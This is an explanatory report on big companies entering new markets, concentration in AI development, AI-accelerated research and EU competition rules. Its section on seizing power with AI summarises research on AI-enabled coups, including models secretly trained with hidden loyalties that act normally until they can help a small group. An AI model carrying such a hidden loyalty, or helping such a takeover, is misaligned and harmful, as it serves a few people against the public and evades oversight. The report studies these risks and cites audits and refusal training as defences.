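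Older research covers large companies in general. In 1987 Michael Porter of Harvard studied 33 big American companies and found that they had sold or closed more than half of the businesses they had bought in new industries. For acquisitions unrelated to the buyer's existing business, the figure was 74%. But a sale doesn't always mean that the acquisition failed. Steven Kaplan and Michael Weisbach found in 1992 that buyers had sold about 44% of the large acquisitions in their sample, and that only a third to a half of the sales they could classify were failures. Buyers were almost four times as likely to sell unrelated acquisitions as related ones, but the study found no strong evidence that the unrelated ones had done worse.

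This evidence suggests that the 19% failure rate in the envelopment cases is too low, but it doesn't give a success rate for dominant companies entering a second market.

### Google+

Google had an enormous audience when it launched the social network Google+ in June 2011 to compete with Facebook. The project had more than 1,000 staff, whereas its predecessor, Buzz, had barely a dozen, according to Slashdot's *Inside the Failure of Google+*, which summarises a Mashable article. Larry Page reportedly told employees that their 2011 bonuses could rise or fall by 25% depending on how well Google did in social products (Boulton (2011), *Google's Page Can't Buy Social Love*).

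From November 2011, anyone who opened a new Gmail or YouTube account also got a Google+ account. Gonzalez, Cuevas and colleagues (2012) found in *Google+ or Google-?* that between spring and November 2012, the main connected part of the network grew from about 52 million people to 93 million, but its share of all accounts fell from 43% to 32%. By comparison, 99.9% of registered Facebook users belonged to that site's main network in May 2011. Two-thirds of Google+ accounts had no connections, and fewer than 9% of Google+ users had ever posted publicly.

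The researchers couldn't see private posts, so they may have underestimated how much people used Google+. But Google's own data also suggested low use: when it announced in 2018 that it would close the consumer version, it disclosed in *Project Strobe* that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds.

Google could sign people up for Google+, but it couldn't get their friends to use it. Facebook had almost 20 times as many users in the autumn of 2011, according to International Business Times. The same article quotes Steve Yegge, a Google engineer who thought the company had failed to understand how to build a platform. Fortune (2015) attributes the failure to Google underestimating Facebook's network effects and expecting forced sign-ups to make people spend time on the service. People with Google+ accounts could still use Facebook, so the failure fits the tying model of Choi and colleagues,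 in which a tie loses its power when people can easily use both products.

### IBM Watson Health

IBM tried to enter health care by buying the data it lacked. Its Watson computer had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM hoped to use the same brand of AI to advise doctors, insurers and drug companies. It set up Watson Health in April 2015 and spent more than $4 billion on health data and technology companies within about a year, according to Fortune (2016). The largest acquisition, Truven, cost $2.6 billion.

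These purchases did little to improve IBM's best-known medical product, which recommended cancer treatments. The health news site STAT reported in 2018 that IBM had trained the product largely on hypothetical patients devised by doctors at a New York cancer centre, and that some of its recommendations were unsafe. Much of Truven's data came from insurance claims, which record the treatment a patient received and what it cost, but not why the doctor chose it or whether another would have worked better.

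The software also didn't fit into doctors' daily work. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and then shelved it. By then the hospital had switched to a new records system that the Watson software didn't work with.

In 2019 IBM stopped developing its AI tools for drug discovery because of poor sales (DOTmed, *IBM has sold the data and analytics business of Watson Health*). Watson Health reportedly brought in $1 billion a year without making a profit (AIwire, *IBM Watson Health Finally Sold by IBM After 11 Months of Rumors*, 2022). In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of it to the investment firm Francisco Partners for a reported price of more than $1 billion (AuntMinnie, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). The data had value to insurers and drug companies, which paid for it both before and after IBM bought it, but it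 couldn't support the use IBM had bought it for.

### Haven

In January 2018 Amazon, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the investment company Berkshire Hathaway announced a joint venture to improve their employees' health care and reduce its cost. Shares in American health insurers fell the same day. The venture, later named Haven, hired the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande as its chief executive. Its main assets were its owners' money and their workforce of about 1.2 million people. The companies never published a budget for Haven and closed it in early 2021.

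Although large for an employer, that workforce was small for a buyer of health care. Americans mostly use hospitals near their homes, so an insurer needs many customers in one city to bargain for lower prices there. Even if all 1.2 million employees had lived in the United States, spread evenly across it, they would have made up fewer than four in every 1,000 residents, not counting their families. A hospital would have lost little business by refusing them a discount.

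Haven's owners also ran their own health projects. Amazon bought the online pharmacy PillPack in 2018 and later started a medical service for its employees. An idea that worked could therefore spread without Haven, so each owner had less reason to keep paying for Haven.

### Apple's car

Apple started its car project in 2014. It had loyal customers, excellent chip designers and more cash than any carmaker, and it hoped to use these advantages to build a self-driving electric car. At one point it planned a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. The project changed leaders and goals several times, and by early 2024 Apple had scaled it back to a car with driver assistance, to be released in 2028. It cancelled the project that February. The New York Times put the cost at more than $10 billion.

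Apple lacked a reliable self-driving system. In the year to November 2023, its test cars drove about 450,000 miles in California, compared with almost 5 million for Waymo's. Apple also had no car factory, and it looked for carmakers to build its cars much as other companies assemble its iPhones. Hyundai confirmed early talks with Apple in January 2021 but said a month later that the talks had ended. Some Hyundai managers reportedly feared that the company would become a mere contractor for Apple.

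Apple worked on a car for a decade but never put one on sale, so the project would be missing from a list of product launches or a list of closures like Gwern's. Companies can abandon such projects without announcing them, which makes any measured success rate too high.

### Amazon's cloud business

Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, has called it a myth that Amazon began renting out computers because it had spare ones after the Christmas rush. That popular story resembles the case of the meatpackers, who filled their rail cars with groceries, but Vogels said outside customers would have used up Amazon's spare capacity within two months.

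Amazon's managers say its cloud business began because engineers in the early 2000s kept building the same storage and databases for each new project. The company decided to build these parts once, as standard services for any team to use, and in 2003 two employees, Benjamin Black and Chris Pinkham, proposed selling computing power to outsiders too. Amazon launched its storage service in March 2006 and began renting out servers by the hour that August. Its own online shop didn't move all its web servers to the cloud service until 2010.

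Amazon therefore reused its experience of running very large computer systems rather than its shoppers, its data or its idle machines. It met little competition at first, since most computer suppliers wanted to sell whole machines or long contracts. A start-up could try the service for a few dollars, so Amazon learned what customers wanted before it had to build on a large scale. In 2024 the cloud business produced more than half of the company's operating profit. People who took part may remember the success as more deliberate than it was, but the dates at least are hard to reconcile with the story about Christmas.

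### Android

Google bought Android, then a small start-up, in 2005 for a reported $50 million, and the first Android phone went on sale in October 2008. Langus and Lipatov think Google was probably defending itself, because Apple, Microsoft or Nokia could have built their own search and maps into phones and displaced Google's. Google earned its money from advertising, so it could give Android away, whereas Microsoft charged phone makers for Windows Mobile.

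The iPhone had made older phones look outdated, and manufacturers such as HTC, Motorola and Samsung urgently needed software that could compete with it. In the United States, only AT&T sold the iPhone until 2011, so its rival Verizon had good reason to promote Android phones heavily. By late 2011 Android ran on about half of all new smartphones. Google's contracts with phone makers, which later led to antitrust cases against it, mostly determined which apps those phones carried, so they don't explain why manufacturers wanted Android.

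### Conditions that separate these cases

The cases differ more clearly in who controlled the thing that was hardest to get than in money or audience size. All of these companies had enough money, and Apple spent about 200 times as much on a car it never sold as Google paid for Android. A large audience wasn't decisive, since Google had one when Google+ failed, and Amazon hardly used its own to build a cloud business.

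| Case | Hardest thing to get | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Google+ | People's networks of friends | Facebook |
| Watson Health | Evidence of which treatment suits which patient | Hospitals, in part |
| Haven | Bargaining power over local hospitals | Large local insurers |
| Apple's car | A reliable self-driving system and a factory | Waymo and the carmakers |
| Amazon's cloud | Experience of running huge computer systems | Amazon |
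| Android | Phones and mobile networks to carry it | Manufacturers and network operators |

Amazon already had what it needed, while Google got what it lacked from phone makers by offering them something they badly wanted. In the failures, outsiders had little reason to help. Hospitals would have earned less if Haven had succeeded, and friends had nothing to gain from leaving Facebook unless they all left together. Both successful products also arrived when customers had few good alternatives.

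Six famous cases can't establish a rule, particularly when the outcomes were known before anyone looked for the causes. Other patterns fit just as well. For example, both successes reached the market before 2010 and all four failures came later, but that doesn't mean expansion stopped working in 2010. Internet Explorer is also an awkward case, because Microsoft won even though Netscape already had most of the users. Default placement may have helped Internet Explorer more than Google+ because a browser is useful even to someone whose friends use a different one.

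A better test would start with every new market that a group of large companies tried to enter in a given year, including projects they cancelled before launch. Before anyone knew the results, researchers would record who controlled the scarcest input. They would then follow all the attempts for about ten years. Until someone does this, these conditions can help an investigator decide what to look for in a new case, but not estimate the odds of success.

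## From market power to control over advanced AI

A company that wins a second market may still have little say over the technology it sells there. Apple decides how Siri reaches iPhone users, for example, but Google trains the models that the next Siri depends on. Control over advanced AI means deciding what the most capable systems do, who may use them, and who can build the next ones. A large share of sales doesn't automatically give a company any of these powers.

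### Sales without control, and control without sales

Moonshot AI could become the most widely used developer in the world without controlling what people do with its Kimi models. Anyone who has downloaded one can retrain it, and Moonshot can't take it back. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff makes no sales from it, but it alone decides what to use the model for. ASML doesn't sell AI services, but chipmakers need its machines to make the most advanced chips. ASML and the Dutch government, which licenses its exports, therefore affect who can build the next models.

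*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* uses the term "private governance" for cases where a company's contracts and technical decisions set conditions that matter to society and that the people affected can't easily negotiate. It describes the risk as greatest when four conditions hold at once: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, they can't easily replace the provider, they can't see how it makes decisions, and they have no effective way to get a decision reviewed. Market share is evidence only of how easily people can replace the provider, and even then it can be misleading. A hospital whose records software works with only one AI model depends on that model's developer, even if the developer has only 5% of the market.

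### More developers and lower prices

The case that AI remains competitive rests mainly on prices and on how often the leaders change. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with figures up to April 2026, defines the "AI Economic Frontier" as the line through the cheapest language models at each level of quality. The number of developers with a model on this line rose from two to eight in three years, and developers usually stay on it for only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of companies developing language models grew from 9 to 47, and the number of models on offer from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period.

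This is good evidence of competition for ordinary customers, but it doesn't mean eight companies have equally capable models. A cheap model of modest quality can be on the line if nobody sells an equally good one for less. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, counts only four substantial providers of closed models, meaning models that customers can use but not download.

Falling prices are also weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because even a monopolist has a reason to cut its price when chips and training methods improve, though usually by less than its costs have fallen. The frequent changes at the top are harder to reconcile with a monopoly. The OECD adds that customers' bills may rise even if the price per token falls, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price per token falls by 80% and a task takes ten times as many tokens, the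 task costs twice as much.

### How far open-weight models trail

The gap between open and closed models indicates how long a leading developer can keep an ability to itself. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this gap in days. For each open-weight model, he finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on an Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. A month later it was 93 days behind because no better open model had appeared.

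Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI uses its own capabilities index, which combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public tests with results on eight with secret questions.

| Measure | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
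| Epoch AI, average for the best open-weight models | Since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | After January 2025 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, secret tests | After January 2025 | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and secret tests suggests that some open models look better than they are, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar questions. Earlier gaps were also a few months long. Raschka puts Llama 3.1, Meta's largest open model of 2024, at 71 days behind on release and DeepSeek's R1 at 130 days. The gap was much wider in 2023. SemiAnalysis, a research company, gives Meta's Llama 2 a combined score of about 40 on four tests, compared with 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 95.5.

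Open models also limit what closed ones can charge. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, and when Kimi came out, only Opus scored higher on Artificial Analysis's main index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

It is less clear whether open developers could keep up without the leaders. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese developers released no flagship model for about two months after Anthropic tightened its defences against distillation, and some observers took this as proof that they relied on it. 佘 (2026) replies in the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro then arrived despite the defences, and that Moonshot attributes the gains of the earlier K3 to its own changes in model design. This is a fair answer to the claim that Chinese models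 depend entirely on copying, but it doesn't rule out some copying, since a developer can keep using outputs it had already collected.

Even a free model may not spread power very widely. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that the best closed models may stay ahead and that people may need capital to profit from open ones. The size of open models supports the second point. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill about 1,000 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of twelve Nvidia H100 chips. A small business can rent such a model from a cloud company, but then it depends on the cloud company instead.

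### Costs, shared suppliers and unreleased models

Training a leading model is becoming much more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that since 2020 the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that spent $100 million on a model would need about $4.3 billion for one three years later. Most developers also depend on the same few companies for chips, chip manufacturing and data centres, so a count of 47 developers overstates the number of independent sources of AI.

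Marty and Warin (2025) argue in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* that data and compute, more than talent or clever algorithms, determine who can train the most capable models. They acknowledge that DeepSeek got close to the leaders with less compute, but think such efficiency eases the constraint without removing it. They also discuss the opposing view, that open data, machine-generated data and better algorithms let newcomers enter the market. The record of open-weight models fits both views. Newcomers have repeatedly matched a leading model within months, but reaching that level first has taken much more money. Nearly all the companies that have done either are in the United States or China, so those two governments have far more influence over them than any others.

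The most important omission in the OECD's price data and Raschka's comparison is that they cover only models on public sale. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that their staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached a given score earlier in private, so the true gap could be longer than 93 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest that the company made one big jump and then continued at its old pace, but that its internal models rule this out.

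### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the next models. If a better model speeds up this work, its successor arrives sooner and speeds up the work further. A developer could run this research loop entirely on unreleased models, without the customers that a data feedback loop needs.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers would need for overall progress to double. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better training methods, and AI assistance improves only the methods. Suppose each normally contributes half:

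before: 0.5 (compute) + 0.5 (methods) = 1

after: 0.5 (compute) + 1.5 (methods) = 2

The methods then have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so Cotra assumes a simple formula in which labour and chips matter equally:

progress in methods ∝ √(research labour × chips for experiments)

With the same number of chips, tripling this progress takes nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that they now need tenfold help. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that they get about twelvefold help. Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

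Under the same formula, a developer with twice as many chips for experiments makes about 1.4 times as much progress with the same staff. If AI eventually does the research itself, chips will supply the research labour as well as run the experiments, and a developer with twice as many will make twice as much progress.

### Evidence that the loop has started

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes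 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check that evidence. The redaction is a reasonable commercial precaution, and it also shows that Anthropic thinks knowledge of its research methods would help rivals catch up.

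OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. METR's analysis of these data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

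A research loop could produce such a break, but so could a company's recovery from a period of slow progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining although they came out almost three years apart. If progress stalled and then resumed, the later gains look faster than they would have after steady progress. Some of the apparent change may also come from the measurement, since OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

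The blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar argument about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, which looks like Anthropic adopting a method that OpenAI had used earlier. If AI assistance were causing both changes, one might expect progress in the leading models to have sped up twice.

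These objections considerably weaken the loss data as evidence of a loop. They weaken METR's study of Anthropic less, because it drew on internal evidence that the critics haven't seen. If the critics are right, OpenAI's breakthrough gave it a lead for about a year, until a rival used the same approach to overtake it.

### When a lead would grow

A company that follows the leader's path exactly, three months later, will fall further behind in capability if progress speeds up for both. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a three-month delay means a gap of 3.5 points. If that rate doubled for both companies, the same delay would mean a gap of 7 points.

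The delay between leader and follower grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress. For example, a follower might start three months behind a leader that needs six months for the next big improvement. If the follower has fewer chips and needs nine months, the delay grows to six months. If it has learned how the leader did it and needs only four months, the delay shrinks to one.

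The leader is more likely to widen its lead if it has more compute, keeps its best model for its own researchers and prevents its methods from leaking. Methods can leak when employees change jobs, because they take much of what they know with them. Selling the model also helps competitors, who can use it in their own research and perhaps train on its outputs. Rivals catch up more easily when new ideas become harder to find, because the leader slows down first.

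At the end of 2025, several developers had roughly similar amounts of compute. A research loop could therefore put three or four of them far ahead of everyone else while keeping them close to one another. That would change if one company's lead in methods brought in enough money or government support to buy a large share of the world's new chips.

### What economists expect

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), say that AI developers compete fiercely today but expect pressure towards concentration. They point to the high fixed cost of training, which a developer can spread over many industries. They worry that one or two developers could come to dominate the market, that vertically integrated companies could favour their own models, and that the winners could eventually gain political as well as economic power.

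Their argument about fixed costs is based on compute. But rising costs lead to fewer developers only if the market grows more slowly than the costs do. Suppose training a frontier model costs 5 and all developers together earn 30 before paying for training. At most six can recover their costs. If the training cost rises to 17.5 and earnings double to 60, only three can. If earnings also rise 3.5-fold, to 105, six still can. The OECD's figures show no tipping so far. However, many developers are still spending investors' money, so there may now be more of them than the market can support.

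In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright model companies whose products improve as customers use them. The OECD cites their work, together with Korinek and Vipra's, on how data feedback and self-improving models could strengthen an early leader. Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning that benefits all customers from learning about one customer, which mainly makes that customer reluctant to leave. In their model, how long a data advantage lasts depends on the shape of the learning curve. Suppose quality rises by one point each time the number of users doubles. A company with ten times as many users as its rival is then always about 3.3 points ahead. If learning instead stops at five million users, any two companies above that number have equal quality.

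The studies of search engines and retail forecasts found that additional data helps less and less, which favours firms that are trying to catch up. Continuous training on users' reactions may be different. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes it, in a forecast, as the first clear technical area in which closed developers could dominate, because developers who release a model for download don't see how people use it.

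Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton's *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025) examines who benefits if AI has few suppliers. It considers an economy in which businesses buy AI from a supplier with market power and use it to replace workers. In a simple example of their concern, a worker costs an employer 100, AI can do the job at a cost of 20, and the displaced worker finds another job that pays 85.

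| | Competing AI suppliers charge 20 | One foreign AI supplier charges 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by employers and their customers | 80 | 5 |
| Lost by the worker | 15 | 15 |
| Net effect on the country that uses the AI | +65 | −10 |
| Supplier's profit | 0 | 75 |

The employer adopts AI in both cases, because even 95 is less than 100. With one foreign supplier, however, the country loses the worker's income and gets very little in return. An advantage in data or compute is one possible reason why there is only one supplier. The sharp fall in prices since 2024 suggests that most buyers are closer to the first column for now.

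Concentration among AI suppliers also needn't spread to the businesses that use AI. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, an incomplete draft, expect concentration among users to rise at first, because large companies can more easily afford to adopt AI, and then to fall as smaller ones follow. They put the turning point at about 15% of companies using AI, and current American adoption at about 18%. Their data fit this pattern. From 2010 to 2018, in industries where the share of job advertisements related to AI grew one standard deviation more than average, the largest company's share of sales also grew about eight percentage points more. From 2019 to 2025 there was almost no such link. But their economic model has many AI producers and lets new ones enter, so it can't show what happens when a few suppliers control the best AI models.

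### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state. Someone planning a coup has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the coup could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems can do their jobs, the group no longer needs their cooperation. The group could be military officers, the leaders of an AI company, or a head of state and some allies.

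Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. An institution could openly deploy AI systems that obey its leader rather than the law. A developer could secretly train a model to serve particular people, so that it behaves normally until it has a chance to help them. A small group could have exclusive access to a model much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

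Exclusive access depends most directly on a compute advantage. A developer needs a large lead to have abilities that no rival or government can match, and the research loop is the most likely way to get one. It also needs chips to run the model, because a thousand copies can do far more than one. Secret loyalties depend more on a large market share than on a technical lead, because a hidden instruction is of little use until the model is adopted and becomes very dangerous once the model runs much of a government's software. A president who already commands an army may need neither a technical lead nor a large market share, since an ordinary supplier or an open-weight model could provide AI that follows orders.

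The argument assumes that AI can replace most of the people whose cooperation a coup needs. It also assumes that armies and ministries would hand that work to AI without keeping controls of their own. Courts, rival agencies and competing developers could intervene while a plot was still under way. These are reasons to think a coup would be difficult, though several weaken if the plotters' lead grows quickly. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments and developers to audit models for hidden loyalties, train them to refuse to help with coups, and give several independent institutions access to the most advanced AI capabilities.

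### Losing influence without a coup

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over these roles, institutions can prosper while giving less weight to what people want. People could still vote and shop, but they would have less to bargain with. Changes in one area would also make it harder to resist changes in another. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to write rules that suit them.

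AI can replace human workers even if no company has a lead in data or compute. Competition may speed this up, since a company that keeps human staff while its rivals automate will have higher costs. The OECD's evidence of falling prices and more developers is a reason to worry less about monopoly, but not about the replacement of workers. Once workers have been replaced, ownership of compute matters because it affects who gets the income they used to earn.

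Countries that live on oil revenue provide a partial test. Many of their governments need little tax from their citizens and give them little attention. Norway had firm democratic institutions before it found its large oil reserves, and it remains a strong democracy. This suggests that people could keep their influence if they secured their rights and a share of the income early. The comparison is limited because even an oil state needs people to staff its army and offices.

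Data is more central to Vincent and colleagues' account. Journalists, researchers and artists produce information that AI companies can copy almost for free, so each producer has little power to demand payment. Companies with enough capital to collect and process all this information can then keep most of its value. Vincent and colleagues want the producers to bargain collectively, so that AI companies have to negotiate over the data they use. Collective bargaining would work best for new information that the companies can't get elsewhere, and much less well for text they have already copied.

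### Whether a few developers would be safer

Some people who worry about dangerous AI see advantages in having few developers. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of misjudging the danger and releasing a model that does great harm. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 19% with four developers and 64% with twenty. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse (2016), because the least cautious member of a group can act for everyone.

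Competition can also make each developer less cautious. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that can move faster by skimping on safety. In their model, danger usually rises with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much the teams know about each other's progress. Having fewer developers also makes them easier for a government to inspect and leaves thieves fewer places to steal a model from. If one of them discovers a dangerous ability, it can delay release while others repair their defences. On Raschka's measure, those others would have about three months before an open-weight model caught up, or somewhat longer if the developer's best model was still private.

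The calculation looks less favourable when one mistake can affect everybody. If a single company supplies the whole world, its chance of a serious misjudgement is still 5%, but every hospital and power grid may run the faulty model. With several independent developers, each can find the others' errors, and customers can switch. The coups that Davidson and colleagues describe are also easier when there are only a few powerful companies. Reducing the number of companies does not make them accountable, either. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* warns that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to check what leading developers claim about their systems. Even METR, which got unusually good access to Anthropic, could not publish most of its best evidence.

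OpenAI and Anthropic are now discussing whether competing developers could jointly restrain themselves. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and that each company not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. He acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors where it stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing where competitors stand would increase the danger unless the companies also agreed to slow down.

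Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit because it doesn't measure anything a model learns in later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that difference equals more than 18 months of progress, which a limit on loss alone would not have reflected.

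Two American companies making an agreement would also have to account for other developers. If both paused for six months, Moonshot could match their public models in about three months at its recent pace. It might take longer if it depends on those models' outputs, because it would have no newer outputs to learn from.

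## Laws that limit expansion into other markets

Most laws that limit a successful company's expansion into new markets restrict how it enters them, for example by limiting which data it can reuse or which companies it can buy. The strictest bar it from a new market altogether, as the meatpackers' decree of 1920 did.

### Combining data and sharing it

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers ten kinds of digital service, including search engines, messaging, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. Foundation models are not on the list. The European Commission designates the companies behind the most important services as "gatekeepers". It presumes that a company qualifies if it earns at least €7.5 billion a year in the EU or is worth at least €75 billion, and if the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Gatekeepers must follow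 a fixed list of rules, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that a breach harmed competition. The first six (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) had to comply from March 2024.

A gatekeeper needs a user's consent to combine personal data from a designated service with data from its other services. It must still offer an equivalent, less personalised version to people who refuse. These rules target the privacy-policy tying that Condorelli and Padilla describe. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users either accept such combinations for advertising or pay for a subscription. Meta agreed to offer a less personalised option from January 2026.

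The rule may do little to limit AI training. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. In the court's preliminary view, putting posts from two services into one training set did not combine data about a particular person. If other courts agree, a gatekeeper can train one model on data from all its services, even though it can't freely merge a person's profiles to sell advertisements.

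Consent rules that apply to every company can also make markets more concentrated. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites after the EU's general privacy law took effect in 2018. The sites soon used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated because the sites mostly dropped small ones. The DMA should avoid this problem, since small companies don't have to follow it.

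Another rule bars a gatekeeper from competing with its business customers by using non-public data they generate on its service. The rule resembles Amazon's 2022 promise not to use its independent sellers' data, but covers every designated service.

The DMA also makes Google share search data, including queries and clicks, with other search engines on fair terms. Google has to anonymise the data, and the first version of its dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had entered it within 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a competitor, calculated in 2024 that this left out about 99% of queries. The Cliqz experiment suggests that small search engines need the most help with these rare queries. But rare queries may contain somebody's name or address, so including more of them would increase the risk to privacy. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify what data Google must share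 and whether chatbot makers can have it.

### Bundles and below-cost prices

Tying and default placement have led to some of the best-known cases, including the American search remedies and the EU's order on WhatsApp. The DMA adds a general rule that a gatekeeper can't make people sign up for one designated service to use another.

Laws on predatory pricing limit how far a company can use profits from its core market to sell at a loss elsewhere. In the EU, a dominant company usually breaks the law if its price doesn't cover its average variable cost, which is the average per unit of costs that rise with output. A price above that but below average total cost is illegal if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. American courts also require evidence that the company is likely to recover its losses later.

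These tests are hard to apply to AI because nobody knows how long a chip will last. Suppose a $30,000 chip brings in $7,000 a year after electricity and other running costs. The service makes a profit if the chip lasts six years but loses money if it lasts three. A court would have to choose between these estimates to decide whether the price was below total cost.

A company that dominates one market can break EU competition law by selling at a loss in another market that it does not dominate. In 1996 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a decision against Tetra Pak, which dominated the market for sterile drink cartons, for selling ordinary cartons below cost in Italy. The court considered the two markets closely linked. A dominant search company that gave away an AI assistant could face a similar argument, but the link between search and AI assistants might be weaker.

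### Access to cloud computing

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for their cloud services, AWS and Azure, and gave them six months to comply, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services*. Customers should then find it easier to switch providers or use several at once, according to Nieuws.nl's *Strengere EU-regels voor Amazon en Microsoft* (2026).

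Neither AWS nor Azure meets the DMA's numerical thresholds, which suit a social network better than a business that sells to other businesses. But the Commission can also designate a company after a market investigation, and it opened one into each service in November 2025. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), published in June, gives its provisional reasons. Customers found it expensive to leave, and both companies had apparently invested far more than their competitors. The Commission also thought that the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in how businesses chose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure kept much of the extra demand that AI creates.

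Amazon plans to appeal. Microsoft complains that the Commission ignored "the growing power" of Google, the third-largest provider. Worldwide figures partly support this complaint, since Google's share of cloud spending has been rising while Amazon's has been falling. Google also owns more AI computing power than either Amazon or Microsoft and has a leading model. Leaving Google out is odd if the concern is that a cloud company might favour its own AI laboratory.

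The existing rules deal with only part of that concern. AWS and Azure won't be able to use an AI developer's non-public data to compete with it. But the DMA's duty to offer business customers fair terms applies only to app stores, search engines and social networks, so a cloud company might comply with the DMA even if it gives its own engineers chips first. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) describes a third investigation, which is examining whether the DMA can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing. The Commission could propose new rules afterwards.

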